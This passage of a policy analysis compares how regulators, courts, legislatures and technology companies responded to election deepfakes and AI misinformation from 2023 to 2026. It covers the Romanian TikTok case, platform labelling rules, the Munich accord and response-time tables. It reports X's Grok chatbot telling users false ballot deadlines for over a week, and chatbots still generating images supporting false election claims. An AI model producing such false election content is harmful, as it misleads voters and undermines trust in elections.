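On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist running as an independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. He had been especially prominent on TikTok. Twelve days later, Romania's Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the result, partly because the country's intelligence services had found that Russian influence operations had manipulated social media in his favour. As Albert (2024) points out in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, the ruling rested on Romanian election law, so the court did not have to decide whether TikTok had broken EU rules.

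The Commission had to decide exactly that, and at first it moved almost as fast as the court.

| Step | Date | Days after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Commission asks TikTok for information | November 29, 2024 | 5 |
| Commission orders TikTok to preserve election data | December 5, 2024 | 11 |
| Constitutional Court annuls the first round | December 6, 2024 | 12 |
| Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok | December 17, 2024 | 23 |
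| Commission spokesman describes the investigation as continuing | October 8, 2026 | 683 |

Opening proceedings commits the Commission to an investigation and lets it order temporary measures or accept promises from the company. The Commission has still not decided whether the company broke the law. But the data order was binding, so it counts as a use of the Commission's powers, and it took 11 days.

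### How much of the case involved AI?

As far as anyone has shown, very little of the case involved synthetic media. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two subjects for the investigation: whether people used coordinated fake activity or automation to exploit TikTok's recommendation system, and how TikTok handled political ads and paid political content. The announcement does not mention deepfakes or generative AI.

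The evidence made public so far also points to organised people, fake accounts and money. Romanian intelligence described a "highly organized" campaign by accounts with identical messages (SiliconANGLE, 2024). It also alleged that one TikTok user had paid influencers $381,000 to promote Georgescu, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TikTok investigated by European Commission for alleged interference in Romanian election*. TikTok denied the allegations and said it does not accept paid political ads, but influencers can take money without the platform's involvement.

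Volunteers did some of the work. Albert cites research that found organisers using the messaging app Telegram to send campaign material to thousands of supporters, with instructions to personalise it before posting. Small differences between posts made it harder for software to recognise them as spam. Such coordination is not necessarily illegal, and Telegram was too small in the EU for the DSA's strictest duties to apply.

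TikTok later disclosed that a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a company that sells fake engagement, had posted comments promoting Georgescu and a nationalist party, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). TikTok dates that activity to December 2024, so it cannot explain Georgescu's first-round victory on November 24.

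AI did play a part in a broader sense, because recommendation systems use software to predict what each user wants to watch. In an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness, TikTok's main feed strongly favoured Georgescu over a rival, Elena Lasconi. But Albert notes that nobody knew how much of this came from manipulation and how much from users who liked his videos. Someone may also have used a chatbot to write comments, though the Commission did not allege this in its announcement.

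A duty to label deepfakes would therefore have made little difference in Romania, even if Article 50 had applied by then. An influencer paid to speak to a phone camera has nothing to label as AI. Rules on paid content fit the case better. In guidelines published 243 days before the first round, the Commission had recommended that platforms give influencers a way to declare political advertising and name the sponsor. It had also recommended rules against fake accounts and enough staff who know the local language and politics.

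### The TikTok case in late 2026

On October 8, 2026, 660 days after the proceedings opened, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that TikTok still risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, stresses that nobody had yet found the company guilty. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), Regnier added that other European elections could provide further evidence about how platforms behave. That evidence could strengthen the case, but continuing to collect it leaves the investigation with no obvious end.

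In November 2026 the Commission told TikTok to change its feed. The decision concerned harm to children and vulnerable users, and TikTok called it "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). No finding on the Romanian election is known as of early December.

The DSA sets no deadline for ending an investigation, and the Commission has legitimate reasons to take time. It has to let TikTok defend itself, and it has to establish what a careful platform would have done. That standard was unclear even to TikTok's auditor, KPMG, which declined to give an opinion on the company's handling of risks in 2024 because it did not know what criteria the Commission was using in its proceedings against TikTok. TikTok also reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024 and more than 5,500 pieces of election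 content from late October onwards, which it could cite in its defence.

In January 2026, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, Romanian members of the European Parliament, called the Commission's response "unacceptably slow" after it told them it was still collecting facts. Barna argued that voters need mechanisms that work during a campaign, because a finding years later cannot undo the effects of disinformation.

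The investigation has had some effect even without a ruling. TikTok changed how it detects and labels political accounts and announced a team of 120 experts for Romanian elections. In March 2025, Romania's digital regulator held its own exercise with platforms before the repeat election that May. The Commission says it monitored TikTok closely during that vote. These steps came in time for the repeat election, but other platforms still don't know what the Commission will punish. Albert warned in 2024 that the problem went beyond TikTok, citing similar coordinated campaigns on Meta's platforms and through Google's ads.

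## Technology companies: policies, the Munich accord and reversals

The largest technology companies had rules on election deepfakes before most governments did. Google announced its first on September 6, 2023, 55 days after the FEC received a petition that the commission took 434 days to decide. Companies needed no vote, hearing or court approval to adopt rules or to drop them, and several had loosened theirs by the US midterms of November 2026.

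### The first rules

From mid-November 2023, Google required advertisers in regions where it verifies election ad buyers to add a "clear and conspicuous" notice to any ad with synthetic images, video or audio that falsely depicted realistic people or events, according to its *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023). Minor edits such as cropping or removing red eyes were exempt. In Axios' *Google to require disclosure for AI in election ads* (2023), a Google spokesperson said the rule built on existing transparency efforts but named no incident that prompted it. If the trigger was the Republican National Committee's AI-made ad of April 2023, Google took between 129 and 158 days to announce the rule.

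Advertisers initially had to write the disclosure notice themselves. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) required them to tick a box instead, and Google would then add the notice to most video ads and to ads in phone feeds. This made the notices more consistent, but Google still relied on advertisers to tick the box.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a similar rule 63 days after Google, on November 8, 2023 (Klepper, 2023, *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads*). The rule took effect 64 days later. It covers ads on social issues as well as elections, and realistic fakes made by any digital method (Meta, 2023, *Helping People Understand When AI Or Digital Methods Are Used*). Two days before the announcement, Meta had confirmed that political advertisers could not use its AI tools for making ads (Paul,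 2023, *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ads tools*). That ban did not depend on advertisers being honest, but they could still make ads with another company's tools.

OpenAI published its election policy on January 15, 2024, six days before the fake Biden calls. The company's image generator, DALL·E, already declined requests to depict real people, including candidates. OpenAI barred developers from using its technology to build chatbots that posed as candidates or applications that discouraged voting. It also barred applications for political campaigning, because it was still trying to find out how persuasive personalized AI messages might be.

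In an update to the same page, OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of five leading US politicians in the month before the November 2024 election. This is evidence that the company enforced the rule. But the figure doesn't show how many requests got through, and many of the rejected requests may only have been meant as jokes.

| Company | Announced | Took effect | What the rule covers |
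|---|---|---|---|
| Google | September 6, 2023 | Mid-November 2023 | Notices on synthetic election ads |
| Meta | November 8, 2023 | January 11, 2024 | Disclosure of realistic fakes in political and social issue ads |
| OpenAI | January 15, 2024 | Some parts already in force | Images of real people, fake candidates, campaigning applications |
| Meta | April 2024 | May 2024 | Labels on AI-made posts by ordinary users |
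| TikTok | May 9, 2024 | No separate date known | Automatic labels on AI content from other platforms |

By February 2024 TikTok had also banned political endorsements that used AI fakes of public figures, according to Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024). TikTok introduced automatic labels that May, according to EU DisinfoLab (2024), a disinformation research group.

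YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, changes footage of a real event, or invents a realistic scene. If an uploader fails to disclose, YouTube can add a label itself, and it can remove videos from people who repeatedly ignore the rule. X relied heavily on Community Notes, the corrections that its users write. It is harder to establish when X's rules took effect.

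None of these policies has a known date of first enforcement, so it is impossible to calculate an enforcement lag.

### The edited Biden video

Meta's main rule on deepfakes in ordinary posts was older than the rules on ads, and a video made without AI exposed the rule's weaknesses. In October 2022 Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter, placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest where she told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment his hand touched her, so that he seemed to be groping her. Versions of the clip went viral in January 2023. That May, a Facebook user posted a seven-second version with a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile".

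Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta's system closed the report without a review, and a human reviewer left the post up after an appeal. The user then went to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

The board ruled on February 5, 2024, between 250 and 280 days after the post appeared. It agreed that the post could stay up because Meta's manipulated media policy banned only videos that were made or altered with AI and showed people saying things they had not said. Only about 30 people had seen this copy, so the case mattered mainly for what the board wrote about the policy.

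The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) called the policy "incoherent". For example, the policy would have banned an AI video of a candidate confessing to taking a bribe but allowed a silent AI video of the candidate taking it. It did not cover audio on its own, so it would not have applied to a recording of the fake Biden call from two weeks earlier. The board also saw no good reason to treat AI fakes differently from fakes made with ordinary phone editing features, which can be just as misleading.

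The board made three recommendations:

- extend the policy to audio, to things people did not do, and to fakes made by any method
- state which harms the policy is meant to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote
- label manipulated media instead of removing it, unless it breaks another rule, and put the label on every identical copy.

The last recommendation addressed a problem in this case. Fact-checkers had already rated other posts with the same clip, but their ratings applied to the video and caption together. This post had a different caption, so Meta did not label it.

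Meta announced new labels in April 2024 and began using them in May, 86 to 116 days after the Oversight Board's ruling. The board probably deserves only part of the credit, because Meta had told it that an update was already planned after a review in 2023. Meta now labels images, video and audio when it detects technical markers from AI tools or when the uploader discloses the use of AI. EU DisinfoLab reports that in July Meta stopped removing manipulated media that broke none of its other rules. The new policy covered much more material but treated it less severely. In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the board welcomed the changes.

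Meta's first label, "Made with AI", drew a backlash from photographers within weeks. Meta applied it to a photograph by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, and to one of an Indian cricket team celebrating a title. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash from photographers over mislabeling real photos* explains that even small edits with an Adobe tool could trigger the label. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers media made or edited with AI, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new label is more accurate but less useful, because it can appear on both a lightly retouched photograph and an invented speech.

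The new labels might have made little difference to the Biden clip. Its maker had not used AI, so the file would have carried no AI markers. Meta can also put a more prominent label on media altered by any digital method, but only when there is a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public on an important matter. The clip, a crude loop with 30 views, would probably not have qualified.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that during 29 days in October 2024, users saw "AI info" labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. Most of this content presumably had nothing to do with elections. Facebook users saw the labels more than 380 billion times and clicked on them or took some other action about 26 million times, or roughly once in every 15,000 views. Very few people looked for the details behind a label, though a label can work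 without a click.

### The Munich accord

On February 16, 2024, 26 days after the fake Biden calls, twenty technology companies signed a joint pledge at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) lists Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok among them. X also signed, and the number of signatories later reached 27.

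Later lists of signatories include Anthropic, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, the image company Stability AI and firms that sell security software. The 27 signatories listed in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* do not include the image-generation company Midjourney.

The accord covers AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates or election officials, or give voters false information about how to vote. The companies made eight commitments:

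1. develop technology such as watermarks that helps people identify AI-made content
2. assess their AI models for election risks
3. try to detect deceptive AI content on their platforms
4. try to deal with it appropriately
5. share tools and good practice with each other
6. tell the public what they are doing
7. work with civil society groups and academics
8. support public education.

The Munich accord gave its signatories a lot of discretion. The AI Elections Accord's full text, *The Commitments*, describes them as "seeking to detect" and "seeking to appropriately address" deceptive content. As TribLive noted, they did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes. The lack of binding requirements probably helped persuade such a range of companies to join. A stronger text might have had fewer signatories, perhaps without X or the smaller AI developers.

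The commitments also ran only "through 2024", before the spread in 2025 and 2026 of video generators that add matching speech and sound. They expired 672 days before the 2026 midterms, and no equivalent agreement is known to have replaced them.

Three months after the signing, CyberScoop reported that officials and researchers were complaining that they had seen too little concrete action. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, published the fullest assessment in February 2025. It looked at three occasions when companies could have reported their progress.

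| Occasion | Companies that gave information |
|---|---|
| Letter from Senator Mark Warner, May 2024 | 85% |
| Progress reports for the accord's website, September 2024 | Fewer than half |
| Brennan Center's request, December 2024 | 12 of 27 |

More companies answered the senator, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, than answered either of the other requests. Only six answered all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across the three requests, the replies covered an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments.

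The details varied just as much. Google described specific projects, including a 25-million-euro contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what those teams did. Stability AI cited its membership in an industry group as evidence that it was working with others.

These results may overstate how well the companies did. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) discloses that the center's staff accepted the companies' claims as truthful and based the final ratings on each company's best answer. They had little choice, because the accord set no common measures and gave outsiders no right to check anything. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) recommends that signatories of any future accord pay into a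 shared fund for independent audits.

Some companies may have done more than they reported. A firm that said nothing in December 2024 may have been busy or seen no benefit in answering a think tank. But the sixth commitment was to be open with the public, so a company that did not report failed to keep at least that one.

### Grok and the ballot deadlines

On July 21, 2024, Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Within hours, X's chatbot Grok was incorrectly answering that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, which implied that the Democrats could not replace him there. Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it carried a warning to check its answers, but people shared screenshots that reached millions.

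Officials from five of the states wrote to Elon Musk on August 5. In their letter, published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), they complained that Grok had repeated the error for more than a week. They asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, which they said ChatGPT already did. Fernando (2024) reported that X then changed the chatbot.

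| Step | Date | Days after the first false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok gives false deadlines | July 21, 2024 | 0 |
| X corrects the answer | July 31, 2024 | 10 |
| Five state officials write to Musk | August 5, 2024 | 15 |
| X tells officials it has changed Grok | August 21, 2024 | 31 |

X began sending people who asked about elections to vote.gov, a federal government site, 16 days after the letter and 76 days before the election. X had already corrected the false answer before the officials wrote, so the change protected against similar mistakes. In announcing the change, the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) said X had waited ten days to correct the answer after learning it was wrong.

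X took ten days to correct one factual error in its own product. That was faster than most government responses to deepfakes, but X did not have to write a rule, find a culprit or weigh anyone's free-speech rights. At that pace, the same mistake in the last week before an election would have stayed up through the vote.

The accord that X had signed covered only audio, video and images, so it did not apply to the text Grok had produced. A definition written around deepfakes can easily leave out other kinds of AI error that mislead voters.

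### Did platforms follow their own rules?

In the summer of 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, searched Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok for copies of 12 well-known fakes that journalists had already exposed. To pass this test, a platform only had to recognise images and videos that were already in the news, which did not require a good deepfake detector.

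Frances-Wright and Meyer (2024), in *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content*, identified 154 posts that the platforms had neither removed nor properly labeled. The posts had at least 51 million views, excluding those on Facebook and Instagram, for which the researchers could not get figures. On X alone, unlabeled posts of a video with a cloned Biden voice swearing after he left the race had more than 28 million views. AI images that suggested Taylor Swift and her fans supported Trump had 17.2 million views on X and TikTok.

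One of the fakes was a video in which Kamala Harris seemed to talk nonsense about yesterday and tomorrow. Fact-checkers exposed it when it first circulated in 2023, but it returned in July 2024, and the researchers found several unlabeled posts of it on X.

Frances-Wright and Meyer suspected that the platforms had no systematic way of detecting AI content, and noted that an ordinary reverse image search could find many of the copies. The test did not measure how often the platforms failed, though, because nobody counted the copies they had labeled or removed. Meta was also labeling hundreds of millions of items by that October. Its system probably worked when a file still contained technical markers or the uploader was honest, and missed copies that had lost their markers as people downloaded and reposted them.

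A later test in Ireland gives actual rates. Before the presidential election of October 24, 2025, four companies agreed to review posts flagged by EDMO Ireland, part of a network of researchers and fact-checkers that the EU helps to fund. The researchers reported only material that they thought broke the platforms' own rules. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, give these results for AI-made content:

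| Platform | Items reported | Items acted on |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | 8 |
| TikTok | 10 | 5 |
| Instagram | 3 | 0 |
| Facebook | 2 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 0 |

These numbers are small, but the platforms knew that the researchers were watching and had agreed to respond quickly. Across reports of all kinds, TikTok responded in about 6 hours on average and Meta in about 8, but Meta usually decided to do nothing. Its representatives said Meta did not allow AI impersonations of real people, yet it took no action on four reported items with AI images of real people. TikTok removed several AI videos from one account but left up three similar ones. Neither the researchers nor, apparently, the companies' representatives could explain such differences.

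Platforms acted on all 49 posts that broke Irish law, most of which were photographs of spoiled ballots. A clear law seems to have worked better than the companies' own rules, although a photograph of a ballot is also much easier to judge than a possible deepfake.

The most serious fake appeared on October 21, three days before the vote. It imitated a bulletin by the national broadcaster and announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn and that the election was cancelled. The YouTube version had an AI label but the Facebook version did not, according to ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025). YouTube closed the account soon after receiving a report, but the account had been active since early September and had already published at least two other false videos.

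ISD and an Irish civil society group also found 43 election posts with AI-made media, of which only about six (14%) carried a label. The platforms they studied included X, which had not taken part in the reporting scheme because it had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023.

### What companies loosened from 2025 on

On January 7, 2025, 63 days after the US presidential election, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. Since 2016 the company had worked with outside organisations that rated posts for accuracy, and by the end there were more than 90 of them. Meta replaced the US fact-checkers with Community Notes but kept those in other countries. It also cut back its automated search for content that broke its rules.

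Meta called its announcement "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accepted that the company would catch "less bad stuff" as a result. Meta said it wanted to stop removing legitimate posts by mistake, but politics may also have played a part. Campaigns & Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day* notes that Trump and his allies had accused Meta of bias against conservatives, and that Zuckerberg had sought a closer relationship with Trump after the election.

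Meta's decision to end its US fact-checking program in 2025 weakened the compromise it had reached in 2024. Meta had stopped removing most deepfakes in July 2024, but if fact-checkers rated one as false or altered, it still covered the post with a warning and showed it to fewer people. American fact-checkers could also rate fakes made without AI, including some copies of the edited Biden video, with the same effect. Community Notes add information but do not slow a post's spread, according to a letter to Zuckerberg from 19 Democratic members of Congress (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026).

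Other companies pulled back from fact-checking too. By September 2025 Google and Microsoft had withdrawn from the parts of the EU's voluntary code that committed YouTube and LinkedIn to working with fact-checkers. Google and Meta also stopped selling political ads in the EU, though that made their policies stricter.

OpenAI's limits on depicting public figures seem to have loosened as well. In 2024 the company said it generally refused to generate images of real people. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) does not mention such a refusal, and gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. It describes a narrower measure from October 2026, under which ChatGPT produces cartoon-like pictures when users ask for scenes of election interference or images that might discourage voting. OpenAI says this leaves room for social commentary while making people less likely to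 mistake the pictures for evidence. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that in late 2026 commercial video tools still blocked many requests to depict real politicians.

OpenAI's ban on campaigning became narrower too. In 2024 it barred anyone from using its tools to build applications for political campaigns. By 2026 campaigns could use the tools for internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing, but not for mass-producing campaign messages. OpenAI argued that campaigns should be able to do "responsible, human-directed work" with AI. That is reasonable, since a translated leaflet or an internal memo deceives nobody, but the company now has to distinguish ordinary writing from mass persuasion.

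| Measure | Position in 2024 | Position by the 2026 midterms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's US fact-checking | Could add warnings and reduce a fake's reach | Replaced by Community Notes in 2025 |
| OpenAI's limits on images | General refusal to depict real people | No general refusal in its election policy; cartoons for some election scenes |
| OpenAI's limits on campaigning | No campaign applications | Ban on large-scale campaign messages |
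| Munich accord | 27 companies | Expired at the end of 2024 |

Some safeguards grew stronger over the same period. In 2024 OpenAI attached information about an image's origin to the file, but a screenshot does not preserve that information. In May 2026 it said it would also add SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot, and it began testing a website where anyone can check whether an image came from its tools.

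### The rules for the 2026 midterms

Meta published its plan for the midterms on February 19, 2026, 257 days before the vote. It kept its ban on new political ads just before election day and still required advertisers to disclose some uses of AI. From June 1, when Meta (2026) detected that an ad was made with another company's AI tools, it added information to the ad in a new "About this ad" feature. If viewers have to open the feature to see this information, few probably will, given how rarely they clicked on AI labels in 2024.

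In their letter of August 17, the members of Congress objected that Meta's plan was mostly about paid ads and asked what the company would do about deepfakes in ordinary posts. They also asked how long removals took and how many people Meta had working on elections compared with 2020 and 2024. They wanted answers by September 18, and no public reply is known.

The letter mentions "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer who turned out to be the AI creation of a 22-year-old medical student in India. The account had millions of views before Instagram removed it for fraud. Rules on deepfakes of real people do not cover Hart because she imitated nobody, which may be why Instagram used its fraud rule.

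OpenAI announced its midterm measures on May 27, 160 days before the vote (Axios, *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections*, 2026). ChatGPT directed users to official voting information and, after the polls closed, showed vote counts from the Associated Press. The company did not accept political ads. The cartoon rule was part of an update on October 20, 14 days before the vote, when many Americans were already voting. TikTok set out its preparations on October 5 (Hutchinson, *TikTok outlines US election preparations*, 2026). Google's labeling rule for election ads is not known to have changed.

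The ad rules now had much more to cover. According to People's Daily Online's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-made political ads by October. It put spending on them at more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. Researchers may have become better at spotting such ads, but that could hardly explain such a large rise.

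The Brennan Center studied popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and tested them again in October, just before the US midterms. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. Some still generated images that supported false election claims. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that only one company's image tool had become much safer.

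## Response times side by side, and what explains the differences

The twelve response times in these cases range from about a week to a year and a half, and ten are under eight months. Penalties took much longer. Only three of the nine binding rules have led to a known penalty or court order, and two of those three took more than 650 days from the date the rule took effect.

In the table, numbers in brackets are days since the date in the previous column, except for reversals, where days are counted from the first decision. "Open" means that no such step was known as of December 5, 2026.

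| Measure | Trigger | First decision | Took effect | First penalty or court order | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Fake Biden calls, Jan 21, 2024 | Feb 8, 2024 (18) | Feb 8, 2024 (0) | Nov 21, 2025 (652) | None |
| FEC interpretive rule | Petition, July 13, 2023 | Sept 19, 2024 (434) | Sept 26, 2024 (7) | Open | None |
| FCC rule on broadcast ads | Own proposal, July 25, 2024 | Open (863 so far) | – | – | – |
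| Brazil's deepfake ban | Audio fakes, undated | Feb 27, 2024 | Mar 1, 2024 (3) | By Dec 31, 2024 (305 at most) | Narrowed Sept 1, 2026 (917) |
| Indian ministry's advisory | Gemini's answer about Modi, Feb 2024 | Mar 1, 2024 (about 7) | Advice only | – | Mar 15, 2024 (14) |
| Indian election commission's advisory | Fake film-star endorsements, Apr 2024 | May 6, 2024 (6–35) | Advice only | – | None |
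| EU platform guidelines | Own draft, Feb 8, 2024 | Mar 26, 2024 (47) | Recommendations only | – | None |
| EU deepfake labels (AI Act) | Own proposal, Apr 2021 | June 13, 2024 (1,140–1,169) | Aug 2, 2026 (780) | Open | None |
| South Korea's deepfake law | Fake endorsements, June 2022 | Dec 20, 2023 (538–567) | Jan 29, 2024 (40) | Dec 22, 2025 (693) | None |
| California's ban (AB 2839) | Harris parody, July 26, 2024 | Sept 17, 2024 (53) | Sept 17, 2024 (0) | Open | Mostly blocked Oct 2, 2024 (15) |
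| California's platform law (AB 2655) | Harris parody, July 26, 2024 | Sept 17, 2024 (53) | Jan 1, 2025 (106) | Open | Struck down Aug 20, 2025 (337) |
| New Hampshire's law | Fake Biden calls, Jan 21, 2024 | June–Aug 2024 (132–223) | Not known | Open | None |
| Hawaii's law | None identified | July 2024 | Not known | Open | Struck down Jan 30, 2026 (548–578) |
| Montana's law | None identified | 2025 | Oct 1, 2025 | Open | Blocked for two plaintiffs Sept 16, 2026 (at least 350) |
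| Bills in the US Congress | Republican AI ad, Apr 2023 | Open (at least 1,315 so far) | – | – | – |
| Google's ad rule | Republican AI ad, Apr 2023 | Sept 6, 2023 (129–158) | Mid-Nov 2023 (about 70) | Not known | None |
| Meta's ad rule | Republican AI ad, Apr 2023 | Nov 8, 2023 (192–221) | Jan 11, 2024 (64) | Not known | None |
| Meta's AI labels | Oversight Board ruling, Feb 5, 2024 | Apr 2024 (56–85) | May 2024 (1–60) | Not known | Weakened Jan 7, 2025 (252–281) |
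| Munich accord | Fake Biden calls, Jan 21, 2024 | Feb 16, 2024 (26) | Pledge only | – | Expired as planned, Dec 31, 2024 |
| X's correction to Grok | False ballot deadlines, July 21, 2024 | July 31, 2024 (10) | July 31, 2024 (0) | – | None |

Which event to count as the trigger for the Indian election commission's response is a judgment call. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) describe synthetic videos from April 2024 in which two film actors seemed to endorse a party. Police received complaints about the videos, and the commission issued its advisory in early May.

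The next table gives the range and median in days, with the number of cases in brackets. Where only the month is known, the median uses the midpoint of the possible values. California counts once in the first column. That column excludes the EU measures and the FCC's ad rule because their response times are measured from the institution's own proposal.

| Kind of body | Trigger to decision | Decision to effect | Effect to first penalty or court order | Decision to reversal |
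|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and election bodies | 6–434, median 19 (4) | 0–7, median 3 (3) | At most 305, and 652 (2) | 14 and 917 (2) |
| Legislatures | 53–567, median 178 (3) | 0–780, median 73 (4) | 693 (1) | 15–578, median at least 344 (4) |
| Companies | 10–221, median about 70 (5) | 0–70, median 47 (4) | None known | 252–281 (1) |
| All | 6–567, median 62 (12) | 0–780, median about 30 (11) | Median 652 (3) | 14–917, median 337 (7) |

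These medians are sensitive to the choice of cases and triggers. The sample is small and not random. It consists mostly of well-known cases, and it includes Hawaii and Montana because judges blocked their laws. Two of the four response times for regulators are for Indian advisories that carried no penalty. If Congress counts as slower than every legislature that acted, the legislatures' median rises from 178 days to 365. If Meta's labels were timed from January 2023, when the edited Biden clip went viral, instead of from the Oversight Board's ruling, the companies' median would double to about 144 days.

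### The FEC's 434 days in AI doublings

To convert a delay into AI progress, divide it by the doubling time and raise 2 to the result:

growth = 2^(delay / doubling time)

The FEC's delay of 434 days is about 14 months. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, which gives two doublings over that period, or fourfold growth. If the doubling time is four months, close to METR's later estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, the same delay covers about 3.6 doublings, or twelvefold growth.

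While the petition was pending, the length of task that leading AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew by a factor of somewhere between 4 and 12. METR's measure does not cover how convincing deepfakes are. The legal question, whether a campaign that fakes its opponent's words is fraudulently speaking for that opponent, is the same for a crude fake as for a perfect one. The growth in AI capability would matter more for a rule that depended on what AI could do at the time, such as one that required platforms to use a particular detector.

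Because the growth compounds, shortening a delay helps more than it seems to. At a four-month doubling time, halving the 434 days would have reduced the growth from 12 times to about 3.5 times. Compounding also makes the later stages look much worse than the first. At 131 days per doubling, the median response time of 62 days is about half a doubling, while the median enforcement lag of 652 days is about five doublings, or growth of roughly 30 times.

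### Existing laws and rule-making powers

The fastest government decisions all relied on powers the institution already had. Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's note on the robocall ruling, explains why the agency had no other quick route. The FCC's November 2023 inquiry did not formally propose new rules, so the agency could not use it to adopt any. The agency could still clarify its existing rules, and clarifications take effect immediately. The FCC's rule on broadcast ads, which would have created a new duty, was still unfinished after 863 days.

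The FEC also had an old law that could be stretched to cover AI, so having such a law was not enough by itself to ensure a quick response. Its chairman, Cooksey, listed unclear authority among his reasons for refusing to write a rule, but wrote that each reason was sufficient on its own. If he meant this, a clearer statute would not have changed his vote, though it might have changed a colleague's.

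Institutions that can make rules without a legislature generally seem to have responded faster, with a median of 19 days compared with 178 days for the others. Brazil's electoral court provides the best example of a strong rule made this way. But the power to act quickly only helps if officials want to use it to make binding rules. India's government could make labels mandatory without a new act of parliament, yet Darapaneni and colleagues date the binding rules to February 20, 2026, 721 days after the first advisory.

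Legislatures often took longer to start considering a measure than to vote on it once they had started. South Korea's Assembly passed its ban at most 49 days after a committee took up the subject, but at least 16 months after the fake endorsements.

### Election dates and scandals

The fixed election date explains the timing of many decisions. California's governor signed the state's bills 49 days before the November 2024 vote, and the FEC voted two days after the signing. But the date doesn't explain why fifteen states passed their first election deepfake laws between January 2024 and election day, while Congress passed none and the FCC's ad rule stalled.

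Brazil's court also had a legal deadline for issuing its rules, which no other institution in the table is known to have had. The deadline seems to explain the court's punctuality better than the election date does, but with only one country, it is hard to separate the deadline's effect from that of the court's unusual powers.

Scandals had a less consistent effect. Twenty technology companies signed the Munich accord 26 days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The timing of the FCC's ruling suggests the calls prompted it too, but the FCC had begun its legal work two months before them. Cooley also points out that the ruling does not mention the calls, though one commissioner's separate statement does. In California, a version of the platform bill was already 163 days old when the Harris parody appeared.

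In both places, the incident probably sped up a measure that officials had already prepared. The wait was longer where nobody had prepared one. It was at least 132 days in New Hampshire, where the calls took place, and at least 538 days in South Korea. The FEC already had a petition before it when the calls went out, but it took no public step in response. Google acted without naming any incident.

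### Vetoes and free speech

The FEC and Congress, where several people or groups can block a decision, found it hardest to act. Agencies also disagreed with each other. The Congressional Research Service reports that Cooksey wrote to the FCC's chair on June 3, 2024, objecting that the planned rule on broadcast ads would intrude on the FEC's territory. Three days later, the FEC's vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, wrote that the FCC could contribute its expertise.

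But the number of vetoes matters less than whether the people who hold them disagree. California's bills had to get through a legislature and a governor, and a South Korean subcommittee reached its compromise unanimously. The FEC approved its rule on candidates' security in at most 263 days, even though that rule also needed four votes. Companies, which have few internal vetoes, took a median of about 70 days, longer than the regulators.

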